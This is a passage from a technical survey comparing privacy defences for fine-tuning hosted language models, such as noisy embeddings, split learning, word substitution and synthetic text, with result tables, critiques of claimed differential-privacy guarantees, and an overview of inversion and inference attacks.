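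Shen and colleagues attacked the uploads by looking up each vector's nearest entry in the embedding table. After snapping, each uploaded vector is an entry in that table, so the attack returns the uploaded token, which is correct whenever the noise did not change it. The second column below therefore also gives the share of tokens the customer uploaded unchanged. The task is SST-2, the film-review sentiment task from the BERT experiments, and all figures are percentages.

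| η | Tokens recovered, one upload | Accuracy | Tokens recovered, new upload every epoch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 49.2 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| 50 | 64.5 | 88.2 | 92.5 | 88.2 |
| 55 | 77.3 | 91.3 | 97.6 | 92.1 |
| 60 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 99.1 | 94.1 |
| 70 | 96.5 | 95.3 | 100 | 95.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reaches 95.9%. The model comes within two points of this only when the customer uploads at least 87% of the tokens unchanged.

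The last two columns come from a version that also trains the embedding layer, so the customer has to upload again with fresh noise in each epoch. Training that layer raises accuracy by less than a point and exposes far more of the text. The count somewhat overstates what a real attacker could recover, because it includes a token if any of the attacker's guesses was right, and a real attacker would not know which guess that was. But the true token is likely to come up most often, so a majority vote would still recover many of the counted tokens.

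### Sparing the tokens that matter to the task

Shen and colleagues recover some accuracy by adding no noise at all to the tokens that best predict the label. They score a token t for a class c by adding up, over all the other classes c′,

ln( p(t | c) / p(t | c′) ),

where p(t | c) is the token's frequency in class c. In each class, the tokens with the highest scores escape the noise, up to a total of 1% of the tokens in the training set. On a set of financial news sentences at η = 50, this reduced the loss of accuracy from 6.2 points to 3.7, while the attack still recovered about 61% of the tokens. It hardly helped on a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, because no single word predicts that label.

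The spared tokens have no privacy guarantee, since the customer always uploads them unchanged. They are also a poor choice to expose. For the clinic, the words that best separate urgent messages from routine ones might be "chest", "bleeding" and "overdose". Unless the software smooths the counts, the formula also gives an infinite score to any token that occurs in only one class, which would include many patients' names.

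*SAP* replaces the all-or-nothing rule with a separate budget for each token, so important tokens get less noise and unimportant ones get more. On the financial sentences at η = 50, the attack's success rate fell to 50% and the accuracy loss fell to 2.7 points. Text generation has no classes to compare, so the customer measures how much attention each token receives in a small open model and multiplies this by the size of the token's value vector, because attention layers often give high scores to punctuation.

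### How much protection comes from depth alone

In the best-known result of the 2023 paper, the method raises "empirical privacy", the share of the text that the attack fails to recover, by 62 percentage points and lowers accuracy by about one point. In that experiment the customer held the embedding layer and 6 of RoBERTa-Large's 24 encoder blocks. The table shows the percentage of tokens recovered on SST-2 with no noise and with noise at η = 40.

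| Encoder blocks held by the customer | Recovered, no noise | Accuracy | Recovered, η = 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 | 95.8 | 78.9 | 95.5 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 95.7 | 60.8 | 95.0 |
| 6 | 40.8 | 95.5 | 38.0 | 94.8 |
| 8 | 22.9 | 95.2 | 20.5 | 93.8 |

Of the 62 points, 59 come from the extra layers, and the noise adds fewer than three. In *SAP*, the extra layers also account for most of the 65 points, and the noise adds fewer than six.

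The protection from extra layers has no formal guarantee. It was tested against one attack, which searches for words that would produce the observed vectors and had difficulty working backwards through several blocks. A better attack could recover the words from the same upload. The provider would also have to hand over a quarter of its model.

### Why generated text suffers more than a label

*SAP* has the clearest comparison between classification and generation, because it used the same model, Llama-3 8B, and the same range of noise for both. The generation task was SQuAD, in which the model answers a question about a passage that contains the answer. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and a perfect match scores 100.

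| η | Film-review accuracy (SST-2) | Question-answering F1 (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81.5 | 10.6 |
| 600 | 88.5 | 31.2 |
| 700 | 91.7 | 53.3 |
| 800 | 94.0 | 67.8 |
| No noise | 95.7 | 82.7 |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since guessing gets about 50% on the reviews and almost nothing on SQuAD. But even after subtracting the score from guessing, the model keeps 69% of its noiseless performance on the reviews and 13% on SQuAD at η = 500.

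Classification tolerates noise better than question answering, mainly because a small part of the input is enough to determine a label. A review with a fifth of its words swapped is usually still clearly positive or negative, because many of its words express the same sentiment. An answer to a question often depends on one name or date that nothing else in the passage can replace. If the noise changes a fifth of the tokens at random, a three-token answer stays intact only about half the time.

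Errors also compound when a model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. A model that picks the right token 95% of the time writes a fully correct 20-token reply only 36% of the time. A classifier can also combine all the token vectors into one before the customer adds noise, but a model that has to quote from the input needs the individual tokens.

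Text generation can fail completely under stronger guarantees. In *PrivTune*, Liu and colleagues tested two methods with whole-text guarantees, one of them *DP-Forward*, on two question-answering datasets with Mistral-7B and Llama-3. The models scored close to zero on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a model's answer and the correct answer share in the same order. Low scores are unsurprising because, under a whole-text guarantee, each token's signal is tiny compared with the noise.

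### PrivTune and the test of its guarantee

Liu and colleagues report much better results for PrivTune itself. With RoBERTa-Large on SST-2, it reached 92.5% accuracy, a loss of 3.3 points, with enough noise to hold the success rate of attacks on the text to 10%. With Llama-3, it reached a ROUGE-L of 60 out of 100 on one of the question-answering datasets at the same attack success rate. The paper's conclusion gives the 3.3-point loss as a result for Llama-3, but in the detailed results Llama-3 loses about 6.5 points on SST-2 at an attack success rate of 8%.

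PrivTune adds noise that is only partly random. For each token, the customer's software first computes a fixed shift p*. The shift moves the token's vector away from its nearest neighbours and towards tokens a few steps further off, such as neighbours of neighbours. It also moves the vector away from the average of its class. The software then draws the noise p from a Laplace-type distribution centred on the shift instead of on zero:

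density of p ∝ exp( −(ε / (S·Δ)) · ‖p − p*‖ ).

Here Δ is the sensitivity, and S is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the token's importance. Liu and colleagues intend important tokens to get less noise, but the formula as printed gives them more, because the noise increases with S.

They also state that the method keeps the guarantee of metric LDP, because the noise still depends only on a distance. This is wrong. Write λ for ε/(S·Δ), and c for the shifted position of a token's vector. For an upload y with m numbers, the ratio of the densities under two tokens is

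(λ/λ′)^m · exp( λ′·‖y − c′‖ − λ·‖y − c‖ ).

If the two tokens have the same λ, the triangle inequality bounds this ratio, as it does for ordinary planar Laplace noise. If λ′ is larger than λ, the exponent grows without limit as y moves further away, so no finite bound holds for all uploads. The method therefore satisfies neither metric LDP nor plain LDP with δ = 0.

The problem also affects typical draws. Llama-3's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and in that many dimensions the length of Laplace noise varies by only about 1.6% around its average. Suppose the noise for one token is on average 10% longer than for another. A provider that has narrowed a position down to these two tokens can tell them apart by the length of the noise, and will be wrong about one time in a thousand.

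The shift alone would weaken the guarantee less. If all tokens had equal noise, the bound would still be finite, but it would depend on the distances between the shifted vectors, and the shift can increase the distance between similar tokens. The shift also depends on the message's label, and the importance score depends on other tokens, so the upload for one token reveals some information about the label and those other tokens. The customer could restore a guarantee by using the same noise level everywhere and computing the shifts without the private data. The separate budgets in *SAP* have a similar flaw. Snapping to a finite vocabulary keeps the ratio finite there, but not within the bound that the metric guarantee requires.

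PrivTune has no valid privacy guarantee, so the evidence for its privacy consists of its attack results, and Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the method. In one of their experiments, on a set of blog posts, the fixed shift without any random noise reduced the attack's success from 80% to 12.6%, and the full method reduced it to 8.8%. But when the client part is only an embedding table, a provider that knew the method could compute the shifted position of every token in the vocabulary, trying each class in turn, and look up most of the text. The 12.6% therefore applies only to an attacker who does not know about the shift. The headline rate of 10% may also depend on the attacker not knowing the method, although the random noise should make the full method harder to reverse.

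### Training the model to read noisy embeddings

Another way to recover accuracy is to train the provider's model on noisy input before fine-tuning. *DP-Forward* tried this with extra pre-training on noisy embeddings, which raised accuracy by at most two points. The gain was probably small because the model was already fine-tuned on noisy embeddings of tens of thousands of examples. A customer with a few hundred examples might gain more.

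Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, build a system around this idea. The customer runs ModernBERT-large, a separate open model small enough for an ordinary processor, instead of the provider's first layers. It then averages the resulting token vectors in groups of four, and a small trained layer on the provider's side converts these averages into input for Llama. The provider therefore doesn't have to share any of its own layers, which removes one of the main commercial objections to split fine-tuning.

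Training has two stages. In the first, Yoon and colleagues train all the parts together on public questions and answers, without noise, so that Llama learns to take averaged vectors as input instead of words. In the second, the customer freezes its encoder, adds planar Laplace noise to each average, rescales the result to length 1, and uploads it with the target answers. The provider computes the loss and trains the conversion layer and a LoRA adapter. The customer and provider exchange no gradients, but the provider receives the target answers unprotected.

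The main tests were multiple-choice questions on two sets of synthetic patient descriptions and one set of synthetic legal cases. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Stage 1 only" is the model before any training on medical or legal data.

| Task | Llama 8B: stage 1 only | Llama 8B: no noise | Llama 8B: noise | Llama 1B: no noise | Llama 1B: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Pri-DDX) | 34.6 | 92.8 | 59.2 | 70.7 | 45.4 |
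| Diagnosis (Pri-NLICE) | 31.4 | 90.5 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 48.7 |
| Legal judgment (Pri-SLJA) | 40.4 | 94.7 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 76.9 |

The 8B model loses only four points on the legal task but 21 and 34 points on the diagnoses. A diagnosis may depend on one symptom in a list, which noise and averaging can hide. Averaging over larger groups lowers accuracy further, and on the legal task it falls from 83.6% with groups of eight tokens to 76.3% with groups of 16. Noise again reduces accuracy more when the model generates text. The same noise lowers the 8B model's accuracy by 8 points on multiple-choice questions about common sense and by 18 points on SQuAD.

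Yoon and colleagues did not train a model on clean vectors and then test it on noisy ones, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from training on noisy vectors.

The method gives each vector a metric LDP guarantee with ε = 75, which converts to a plain ε of 150 for vectors of length 1. The conversion requires the customer to limit the vectors' length before adding noise, but the procedure as written rescales them only afterwards. The encoder also mixes information across the whole text, so changing one word can change every vector, and the ε values of the vectors add up. A patient description of 106 tokens produces 27 vectors, for a total ε of up to 4,050, a bound too large to give useful protection. Yoon and colleagues derive this addition rule themselves and rely on attack experiments to argue that the method protects privacy in practice.

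It also makes their comparison with word substitution very uneven. Word substitution gets a budget of 150 for the whole prompt, while their method gets 150 for each vector, yet they describe the budgets as the same. On the first diagnosis task, word substitution scored 23% with about one twenty-seventh of their method's total budget.

For the clinic, the clear-text targets are the more immediate problem, because in the diagnosis tasks the target is the patient's diagnosis. The multiple-choice options also stay in clear text at test time, so the provider sees a shortlist of possible diagnoses even when it can't read the symptoms. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not hide the model's outputs, so it suits customers who only need to keep their questions private.

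### Correcting the output on the customer's side

The provider can't remove the noise because it doesn't know what noise was added, but the customer does, and still has the clean text. Split-and-Denoise, which Mai and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses this information when a customer queries a trained model. The customer runs the embedding layer, adds noise and uploads the result. The provider returns the model's output, and a small model on the customer's machine corrects it using the clean input and the noise.

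The correction does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the customer sends nothing back. It also avoids the accuracy limits from earlier sections, which apply only to someone who has just the noisy upload. But under strong noise, the provider's output contains little information about the text, so the result depends mostly on the small model and the customer gains little from the large one.

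Training is harder because the customer has to return gradients. A gradient computed from a corrected output depends on the clean text, so it counts as a new release and would need its own noise.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, use the same kind of correction during training, but without random noise. They argue that noise cannot work well when a model learns to predict the next token. The provider has a copy of the final layer and can apply it to its own intermediate results to predict the customer's text. Fine-tuning improves these predictions. Noise strong enough to spoil them would also spoil the training, because both depend on the same model.

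Their scheme, PrivPair, divides the model into three parts. The customer runs the first five layers and the last one, and the provider runs everything in between, which stays frozen. The customer also has two small networks that it never shares:

- The first changes the vectors before upload, so that the provider's copy of the final layer can no longer decode them.
- The second corrects what the provider sends back, using the exact change that the first network made.

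The customer trains both networks on unrelated public conversations. The first learns to make the provider's predictions differ as much as possible from the correct ones, while still allowing the second to repair the output. During fine-tuning, the customer updates its own layers as if the two networks weren't there, so the finished model works without them.

Jin and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, on Banking77, where the task is to identify the purpose of a bank customer's request. The last column gives the highest score among four attacks, measured by word overlap between the reconstruction and the original text, where 1 means complete recovery.

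| Defence | Accuracy (%) | Text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.5 | – |
| None | 64.4 | 0.999 |
| Noise on token embeddings, snapped to real tokens | 51.2 | 0.818 |
| Gaussian noise on the uploaded vectors | 48.8 | 0.999 |
| PrivPair | 62.2 | 0.000 |

The Gaussian noise removed about 60% of the benefit of fine-tuning and did not stop the best attack. Across all four models and three tasks, PrivPair lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points compared with no defence. The best attack recovered more in other settings, scoring up to 0.27 on mental-health conversations against PrivPair, compared with at least 0.99 without a defence.

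These are the best text generation results in this group of experiments, but they come with no privacy guarantee. The changes to the vectors are deterministic, so if two texts produce different uploads, LDP holds only with δ = 1, which allows complete disclosure. Jin and colleagues prove results about whether training converges but none about privacy.

The attack results also depend on the provider not learning how the first network changes the vectors. The strongest attack uses a decoder, which Jin and colleagues trained on pairs of texts and unchanged vectors. They argue that the provider could not collect pairs with changed vectors because the first network never leaves the customer. But the provider already knows some of the text, such as the standard header at the start of their sample conversation. It can compute the clean vectors for such a header and compare them with the uploaded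 ones. A few dozen known tokens may not be enough to learn the whole transformation, but the experiments don't test this.

PrivPair also has two gaps that matter to a single customer like the clinic. After each round of training, the customer sends the provider its updated layers, which may reveal the training text. Jin and colleagues leave this risk to other defences such as secure aggregation, which needs several customers. The finished model also runs on the provider's machines without the two networks, so the provider would see every new patient message unprotected.

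## Noisy embeddings compared with defences that change the text

The methods described so far need a provider that accepts vectors instead of text and usually shares some of its model's layers. A customer can avoid both requirements by changing the text before any model processes it, since the result is still ordinary text that a standard fine-tuning service can train on. These input-level defences range from deleting names to replacing the whole dataset with invented messages.

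### Removing names and identifiers

Redaction software searches a text for names, addresses, phone numbers and record numbers, and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. In *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026) tested Presidio, an open-source redaction tool from Microsoft, on hospital records and Enron emails. Language models' summaries of the redacted texts stayed close to those of the originals, as expected, since redaction leaves most of a text unchanged.

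Presidio can only remove what it detects. Batan Arachchige and colleagues point out that it may miss an internal record number such as "MRN 00-34-81-92" or a contact written as "j.holmes ext 74219". Harmless-looking details can also identify a person when someone links them to other sources, as Yue, Du and colleagues (2021) note in *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization*.

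Redaction gives no formal guarantee and does not hide what a message is about. It would leave the clinic's chest-pain message unchanged, because that message contains no name or number. But redaction takes little computation, and a customer can combine it with any other defence.

### Replacing words at random

Word substitution gives a formal privacy guarantee for each word. It works like Split-and-Privatize with only an embedding layer on the customer's side. The customer adds planar Laplace noise with a metric budget η to each word's embedding, then replaces the word with the real token whose embedding is nearest to the result.

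*Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (Qu, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of word replacement at different values of η. At η = 125, "the emotions are raw and will strike a nerve" became "measure emotions : shield and relation strike nearly nerve". At η = 175, the sentence was unchanged. In 1,000 draws for the word "emotions" at η = 100, the word stayed the same 14% of the time, and the draws produced 825 different words in all, including "moods" and "hormones".

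### The same noise with and without the nearest word

Replacing a noisy vector with the nearest word is post-processing, because the choice of word depends only on the vector and a public vocabulary. The word therefore has the same formal guarantee as the vector, so Qu and colleagues could compare the two methods under equal privacy guarantees. The customer held BERT's embedding table, which stayed frozen, and the provider trained the rest of the model for three epochs with the true labels. The provider received noisy token vectors in one version and the nearest words in the other. Qu and colleagues added noise to both the training and the test texts.

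The table shows the results on SST-2, in percent. "Words unchanged" is the share of tokens whose nearest word is still the original.

| η | Words unchanged | Noisy vectors | Substituted words | Noisy vectors, extra pre-training | Substituted words, extra pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 51.3 | 49.2 | 53.6 | 50.9 |
| 75 | 10.8 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 60.9 | 59.1 |
| 100 | 34.0 | 53.0 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
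| 125 | 63.5 | 56.1 | 83.6 | 78.1 | 84.1 |
| 150 | 85.0 | 56.7 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| 175 | 95.1 | 59.7 | 91.5 | 86.9 | 92.2 |
| No noise | 100 | 92.9 | 92.9 | – | – |

At η = 125, BERT scores 56.1% on noisy vectors and 83.6% on substituted words. On QQP, the task of matching Quora questions, it scores 63.2% on noisy vectors, the same as always answering "no", and 82.7% on substituted words.

The noise at η = 125 has an average length of about 6, while two BERT tokens are on average less than 2 apart. BERT's pre-training never included inputs so far from any real token. But along the line between two particular tokens the noise is typically only about 0.2, so the nearest token is often still the right one. Replacing the noisy embedding with that token's embedding removes the noise in all other directions and gives BERT the kind of input it was trained on. Some replacements are wrong, but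 the rest of the sentence often compensates for them.

Qu and colleagues also trained a BiLSTM, an older type of network, which had no pre-training to conflict with the noise. It was nearly nine points less accurate than BERT on clean text, but on noisy vectors it matched BERT at η = 125 and beat it by 2.4 points at η = 175.

Noisy vectors contain at least as much information as substituted words, because the provider owns the embedding table and could find the word nearest to each vector itself. The 27-point gap therefore arises because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train BERT to use that information, not because noisy vectors give more privacy.

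The last two columns of the table support this. Before fine-tuning, Qu and colleagues trained BERT further on books and Wikipedia, adding the same noise and making the model predict the original hidden words. At η = 125, this raised accuracy on noisy vectors by 22 points and on substituted words by half a point. Under heavy noise, the vectors could do better than substituted words, reaching 71.2% on QQP at η = 75, compared with 66.9%.

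Qu and colleagues kept the embedding table frozen during this extra training as well. When they let it change, it drifted towards embeddings that the noise was less likely to turn into other tokens. Accuracy improved at the same η, but only because the noise replaced fewer of the original words.

The formal guarantee is extremely weak at all these settings. For two tokens at distance 1, η = 125 allows the odds to change by a factor of e^125. The typical change is much smaller, a factor of about 26,000, but still enough to identify most words. Even η = 50, where BERT learns almost nothing, allows a factor of e^50, although the typical change is only a factor of about 5. The share of unchanged words is a much better guide to privacy here than η.

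### Sampling a replacement from the vocabulary

SanText, the method of Yue and colleagues, draws the new word directly instead of adding noise to a vector. It replaces word x with word y with probability

Pr[M(x) = y] = C(x) · exp(−½ · ε · d(x, y)),

where d is the distance between the two words' embeddings and C(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent includes ½ because C(x) also depends on the original word. Each of the two factors can change by at most e^(½·ε·d), so together they stay within the metric LDP bound. The software can compute all the probabilities in advance. Sanitising SST-2 took about 2 minutes, compared with 117 for adding noise and searching for the nearest word.

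With GloVe, an older set of word vectors, SanText reached 83.7% accuracy on SST-2 at a metric ε of 3. Adding noise to each word's vector and choosing the nearest word gave 53.5%, and the original text gave 92.5%. Yue and colleagues attribute SanText's advantage over the noise method to avoiding noise in hundreds of dimensions.

SanText also changes fewer words at that setting. In *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy*, Chen, Mo and colleagues (2023) counted how many times an attacker would have to see a word sanitised to identify it with 95% confidence. For "car" at ε = 3, once was enough, which means SanText almost always left the word unchanged. At ε = 2, the attacker would have to see it sanitised 14 times, and accuracy in the paper's test fell from 80% to 58%.

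Chen and colleagues also converted the metric budgets to plain LDP by multiplying them by the largest distance between two words. At a plain ε of 1 to 3 per word, accuracy on SST-2 was no better than guessing with SanText or the nearest-word method, and 70% to 72% with their method, CusText. CusText divides the vocabulary into groups of 20 similar words and replaces each word with a random member of its group, favouring the closest ones. At ε = 1, a word has at most an 8% chance of staying the same, but its replacement tends to be related to it.

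CusText's guarantee covers only words in the same group. The groups are public and do not overlap, so the provider always learns which group the original word came from. If "chest" shares a group with "abdomen" and "shoulder", the provider knows that the patient named a body part but can't tell which of the three it was. No finite ε holds for two words in different groups. Chen and colleagues also left words outside their 65,713-word vocabulary unchanged, apart from numbers, which would expose many unusual surnames in a clinic's files.

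Both methods have a version that can leave common words unchanged. SanText+ treats the most frequent tenth of the vocabulary as harmless and keeps each of those words with a probability of 70%. This raises accuracy at a metric ε of 1 from 51.0% to 78.0%. But when one of these common words appears in the upload, the provider knows that it was in the original.

Yue and colleagues choose the common words by frequency and note that "breast cancer" would count as harmless among breast-cancer patients. The phrase can't help tell these patients apart, since they all share the diagnosis, but treating it as harmless doesn't hide the diagnosis from the provider. CusText+ leaves only standard function words such as "the" and "of" unchanged, and reaches about 75% to 77%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even these words can help an attacker guess the ones around them.

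### RAPT and the words it leaves alone

Hosted services usually train only a small number of extra weights. Li and colleagues tested word substitution with several methods that do this and developed RAPT, which adds two improvements. For BERT, they estimate that substitution replaces 94% of words at η = 25, 85% at 75, 45% at 125, 14% at 150 and 5% at 175.

The table shows their accuracies on SST-2, in percent. Prompt tuning trains a few vectors that go in front of the text, and prefix-tuning adds such vectors in every layer. Both leave the model's weights unchanged.

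| What the provider trains | Substitution, η = 175 | Substitution, η = 125 | With part-of-speech rule, η = 125 | Full RAPT, η = 125 | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt vectors | 68.8 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 62.1 | 88.3 |
| Prefix vectors | 71.5 | 60.7 | 76.8 | 78.9 | 90.7 |
| Low-rank adapters | 79.3 | 68.9 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 91.4 |
| The whole model | 89.7 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 90.5 | 92.4 |

Full fine-tuning comes within three points of the original at η = 175, but that setting leaves 95% of the words unchanged. Prompt tuning loses nearly 20 points at the same setting, so training only a few vectors seems to limit how much the model can adapt. At η = 125, the gap between the training methods is 24 points.

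The first improvement is the part-of-speech rule. The customer replaces only nouns, verbs, pronouns and prepositions, each with a word of the same class. This preserves the sentence's grammar and leaves adjectives, adverbs, conjunctions and numbers unchanged.

The second is a reconstruction task. The customer puts 40 arbitrary public words in front of every example and applies the same random substitution to them. Alongside the main task, the model learns to predict the original 40 words, which trains it to handle altered text without revealing anything private. With full fine-tuning at η = 125, this raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.5%, but with the other three methods it added only about one or two points. The provider must also be able to add a second loss to the training, so an ordinary text upload isn't enough for full RAPT.

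The part-of-speech rule lowered accuracy in some of Li and colleagues' tests on T5, another small language model, although they report that it consistently improves accuracy. With prompt tuning at the weakest noise, the rule reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 76.5% on SST-2 and from 88.7% to 80.7% on QQP. It did help on Llama-3 8B, where plain substitution at η = 125 gave 78.6% and full RAPT gave 85.2%, compared with about 96.5% on the original text.

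The rule also narrows the guarantee to pairs of texts that have the same sequence of word classes and the same words in every unprotected position. If two messages differ in a single adjective, the provider can tell them apart with certainty, and no finite η describes the protection. Results with and without the rule therefore have different guarantees, even at the same η.

The rule leaves adjectives unchanged, which probably explains part of the gain on film reviews, where words such as "brilliant" and "dull" often decide the label. In medical messages, it would also leave sensitive adjectives such as "pregnant", "diabetic" and "suicidal" unchanged, along with most doses and phone numbers.

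Li and colleagues also tested text generation on a task that turns lists of facts into sentences. The customer replaced only the names of people, places and things, used the same replacements in the input and the target text, and put the real names back afterwards. With prefix-tuning under strong noise, the score for word overlap (BLEU) fell from 53.6 to 16.3 with plain substitution and to 43.1 with full RAPT. Restoring names works when the model only has to copy a name from the input to the output, but it does not help when the answer depends on what the name refers to.

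### Noise on single characters

Batan Arachchige and colleagues apply randomised response to every character except spaces. Each character in the text is one of 94 printable characters and stays the same with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 93). The provider's model then attempts to repair the text before carrying out the task. Common words are easy to repair because the context narrows down the possibilities, but context helps little with an unusual surname or a record number.

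The table shows how many words GPT-4o mini restored exactly in the hospital records. The last column is calculated for a six-character word.

| ε per character | Ordinary words restored (%) | Sensitive words restored (%) | Chance that no character changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 42.9 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 5.5 | 70.0 | 17.9 | 14 |
| 6 | 83.1 | 33.9 | 29 |
| 7 | 92.5 | 74.1 | 61 |

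At ε = 5.5, summaries of the damaged hospital records were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals. Batan Arachchige and colleagues found that character noise generally preserved the summaries better than word substitution when both methods protected sensitive words to a similar degree.

The budget applies to each character. The chest-pain message has 47 non-space characters, so its total ε at this setting is about 259. The method also preserves the length of every word, so the provider can tell two messages apart with certainty if their word lengths differ.

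The provider is the attacker and also repairs the text, so it can read every word it restores, probably including "chest" and "pain". Character noise therefore suits a customer who wants to hide names and codes without finding them first, but not one who wants to hide the topic. The right ε also depends on the provider's model, and Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend choosing it by testing against a strong model. They tested single prompts, not fine-tuning, with GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1 8B, both weak by late-2026 standards.

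### Private rewriting

A customer can also have a small model on its own machines paraphrase each message. DP-Prompt, which Utpala and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes the paraphrase private by sampling its words at a high temperature. A language model gives every candidate for the next token a score, and sampling at temperature T picks each token with probability proportional to exp(score / T). If the software limits the scores to a range of width R, changing the input can change any token's probability by a factor of at most e^(2R/T). Half of the exponent comes from the token's own score, and half from the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

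This guarantee covers the whole text, because it holds for any two messages the small model might be paraphrasing. But the privacy budget adds up over the tokens of the paraphrase. With R = 10 and T = 1, each token uses ε = 20, so a 20-token paraphrase uses 400. To bring the total down to 8, the customer would have to raise T to 50. The most likely token would then be only 1.2 times as probable as the least likely one, and the output would be close to random words.

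*SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested private rewriting and CusText on business exam questions. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Text sent to the model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.853 | 0.899 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 1 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 5 | 0.529 | 0.542 |
| CusText, ε = 1 | 0.511 | 0.473 |
| CusText, ε = 5 | 0.631 | 0.649 |

GPT-4o does better than GPT-4o mini on the original questions, but its advantage disappears on paraphrases at ε = 1, because a better model can't recover information that the paraphrase no longer contains. When Mai and colleagues let a version of CusText change only the details a user marked as private, GPT-4o mini's score rose to between 0.69 and 0.74, but the privacy guarantee then covered only those details.

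These tests also involved single questions, and fine-tuning may tolerate more damage in its training examples.

### Synthetic text

The clinic can fine-tune a small open model on its real messages with DP-SGD, then upload new messages written by that model instead of any version of the real ones. If it trains the model to write a message for a given label, it can generate 5,000 urgent and 5,000 routine messages, each already labelled. The same approach works for pairs of messages and replies, so the clinic doesn't have to hide private text in its real replies.

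The guarantee is central differential privacy, which is enough here because the clinic already holds all the messages. Generating text from the finished model is post-processing, so the clinic can produce as many synthetic messages as it likes, and the provider can train on them for any number of epochs, without using more of the privacy budget.

Central noise is much smaller than local noise, but it still removes rare content. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, one real message can make any particular output at most 2.7 times as likely, and three messages together can make it at most 20 times as likely. If only three patients mention an unusual side effect, the model that writes the text will hardly ever mention it unless the side effect also appeared in its public training text, so the hosted model won't learn about it from the clinic's data either.

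Synthetic text protects only the training data. Once the hosted model is in use, the clinic has to send it real messages from new patients, which need a separate defence. Word substitution and noisy embeddings can protect both the training data and the new messages, although the model has to be trained on the same kind of noise.

None of the studies above compared synthetic text with noisy embeddings on the same task, so the size of synthetic text's advantage in accuracy is unclear. The quality of the open model also limits the result, but that model only has to write plausible messages, which may be easier than doing the clinic's task well.

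### Where noisy sentence embeddings fit in

Noise on a sentence embedding protects the whole text, including its topic, length and adjectives. It also preserves context better than word substitution, which may replace the "no" in "no chest pain" before any model has processed the sentence. With a sentence embedding, the model combines the words before noise is added.

The best accuracies for such embeddings, however, came from experiments that trained the client part on the private text. Qu and colleagues tested the more realistic arrangement, in which the customer's encoder is frozen. Even their weakest noise, at η = 175, lowered accuracy by 30 points. Freezing may not be the only cause, because they added planar Laplace noise in all 768 dimensions, where it performs badly anyway.

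Yue and colleagues emphasise a practical advantage of readable uploads. Staff at the clinic can open a file of altered text and check what they are about to send, which they can't do with a file of vectors. The provider can read the altered text just as easily, without having to mount an attack.

The table gives SST-2 accuracy with BERT where a study reported it. The privacy budgets refer to different units and distances, so they cannot be used to rank the methods by privacy.

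| Defence | Unit protected | Guarantee | Accuracy | Readable? | What the provider must support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Identifiers that the software detects | None | Summaries close to the originals | Yes | Text upload |
| Word substitution | One token | Metric LDP, η = 125 | 83.6% | Partly | Text upload |
| Noisy token vectors | One token | Metric LDP, η = 125 | 56.1%, or 78.1% with extra pre-training | No | Vector upload and a shared embedding table |
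| SanText | One word | Metric LDP, ε = 3 | 83.7% | Partly | Text upload |
| CusText | One word within a group of 20 | ε = 1 to 3 within the group | 70–72% | Partly | Text upload |
| RAPT | One noun, verb, pronoun or preposition | Metric LDP, η = 125, for those words only | 90.5% with full fine-tuning | Mostly | Text upload and a second training loss |
| Character noise | One character | LDP, ε = 5.5 | Summaries about 80% similar | After repair | Text upload and a model that can repair the text |
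| Private rewriting | Whole text | LDP, with a budget that grows with output length | F1 of 0.50–0.53 on business questions, against 0.85 | Only at a large ε | Text upload |
| Synthetic text | One record, in training only | Central (ε, δ) | No comparable result | Yes | Text upload |
| Noisy sentence embedding | Whole text | LDP, ε = 8 per upload | About 75% with a trained client part | No | Vector upload and most of the model shared |

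## What attackers recover from noisy embeddings

Epsilon sets an upper bound on what any attacker can learn, including attackers nobody has thought of yet. An attack experiment measures what one attacker learned, which is only a lower bound on leakage. Even if that attack fails, a better one may succeed.

The two can be put on the same scale. Suppose an attacker has to guess which of two equally likely messages produced an upload. Under a guarantee of ε with δ = 0, the guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1). Conversely, an attacker who is right with probability p shows that ε is at least

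ln( p / (1 − p) ).

If an attacker succeeds 80% of the time, ε is at least 1.4. Showing that ε is at least 8 would require a success rate of 99.97%. Attacks can therefore disprove a claimed guarantee but cannot prove one, even if many of them fail.

### Three kinds of attack

*Embedding inversion* reconstructs the text. The attacker holds an embedding and usually a copy of the client part, so it can compute the clean embedding of any text it wants to try.

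*Attribute inference* predicts a private trait, such as the author's age. The attacker collects other texts for which it knows the trait, computes their embeddings, trains a classifier on them and applies it to the customer's embeddings.

In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training set. The attacker already has the text and queries the finished model, which tends to be more confident about texts it was trained on. This is mostly a threat from outsiders, because the provider receives the whole training set in noisy form.

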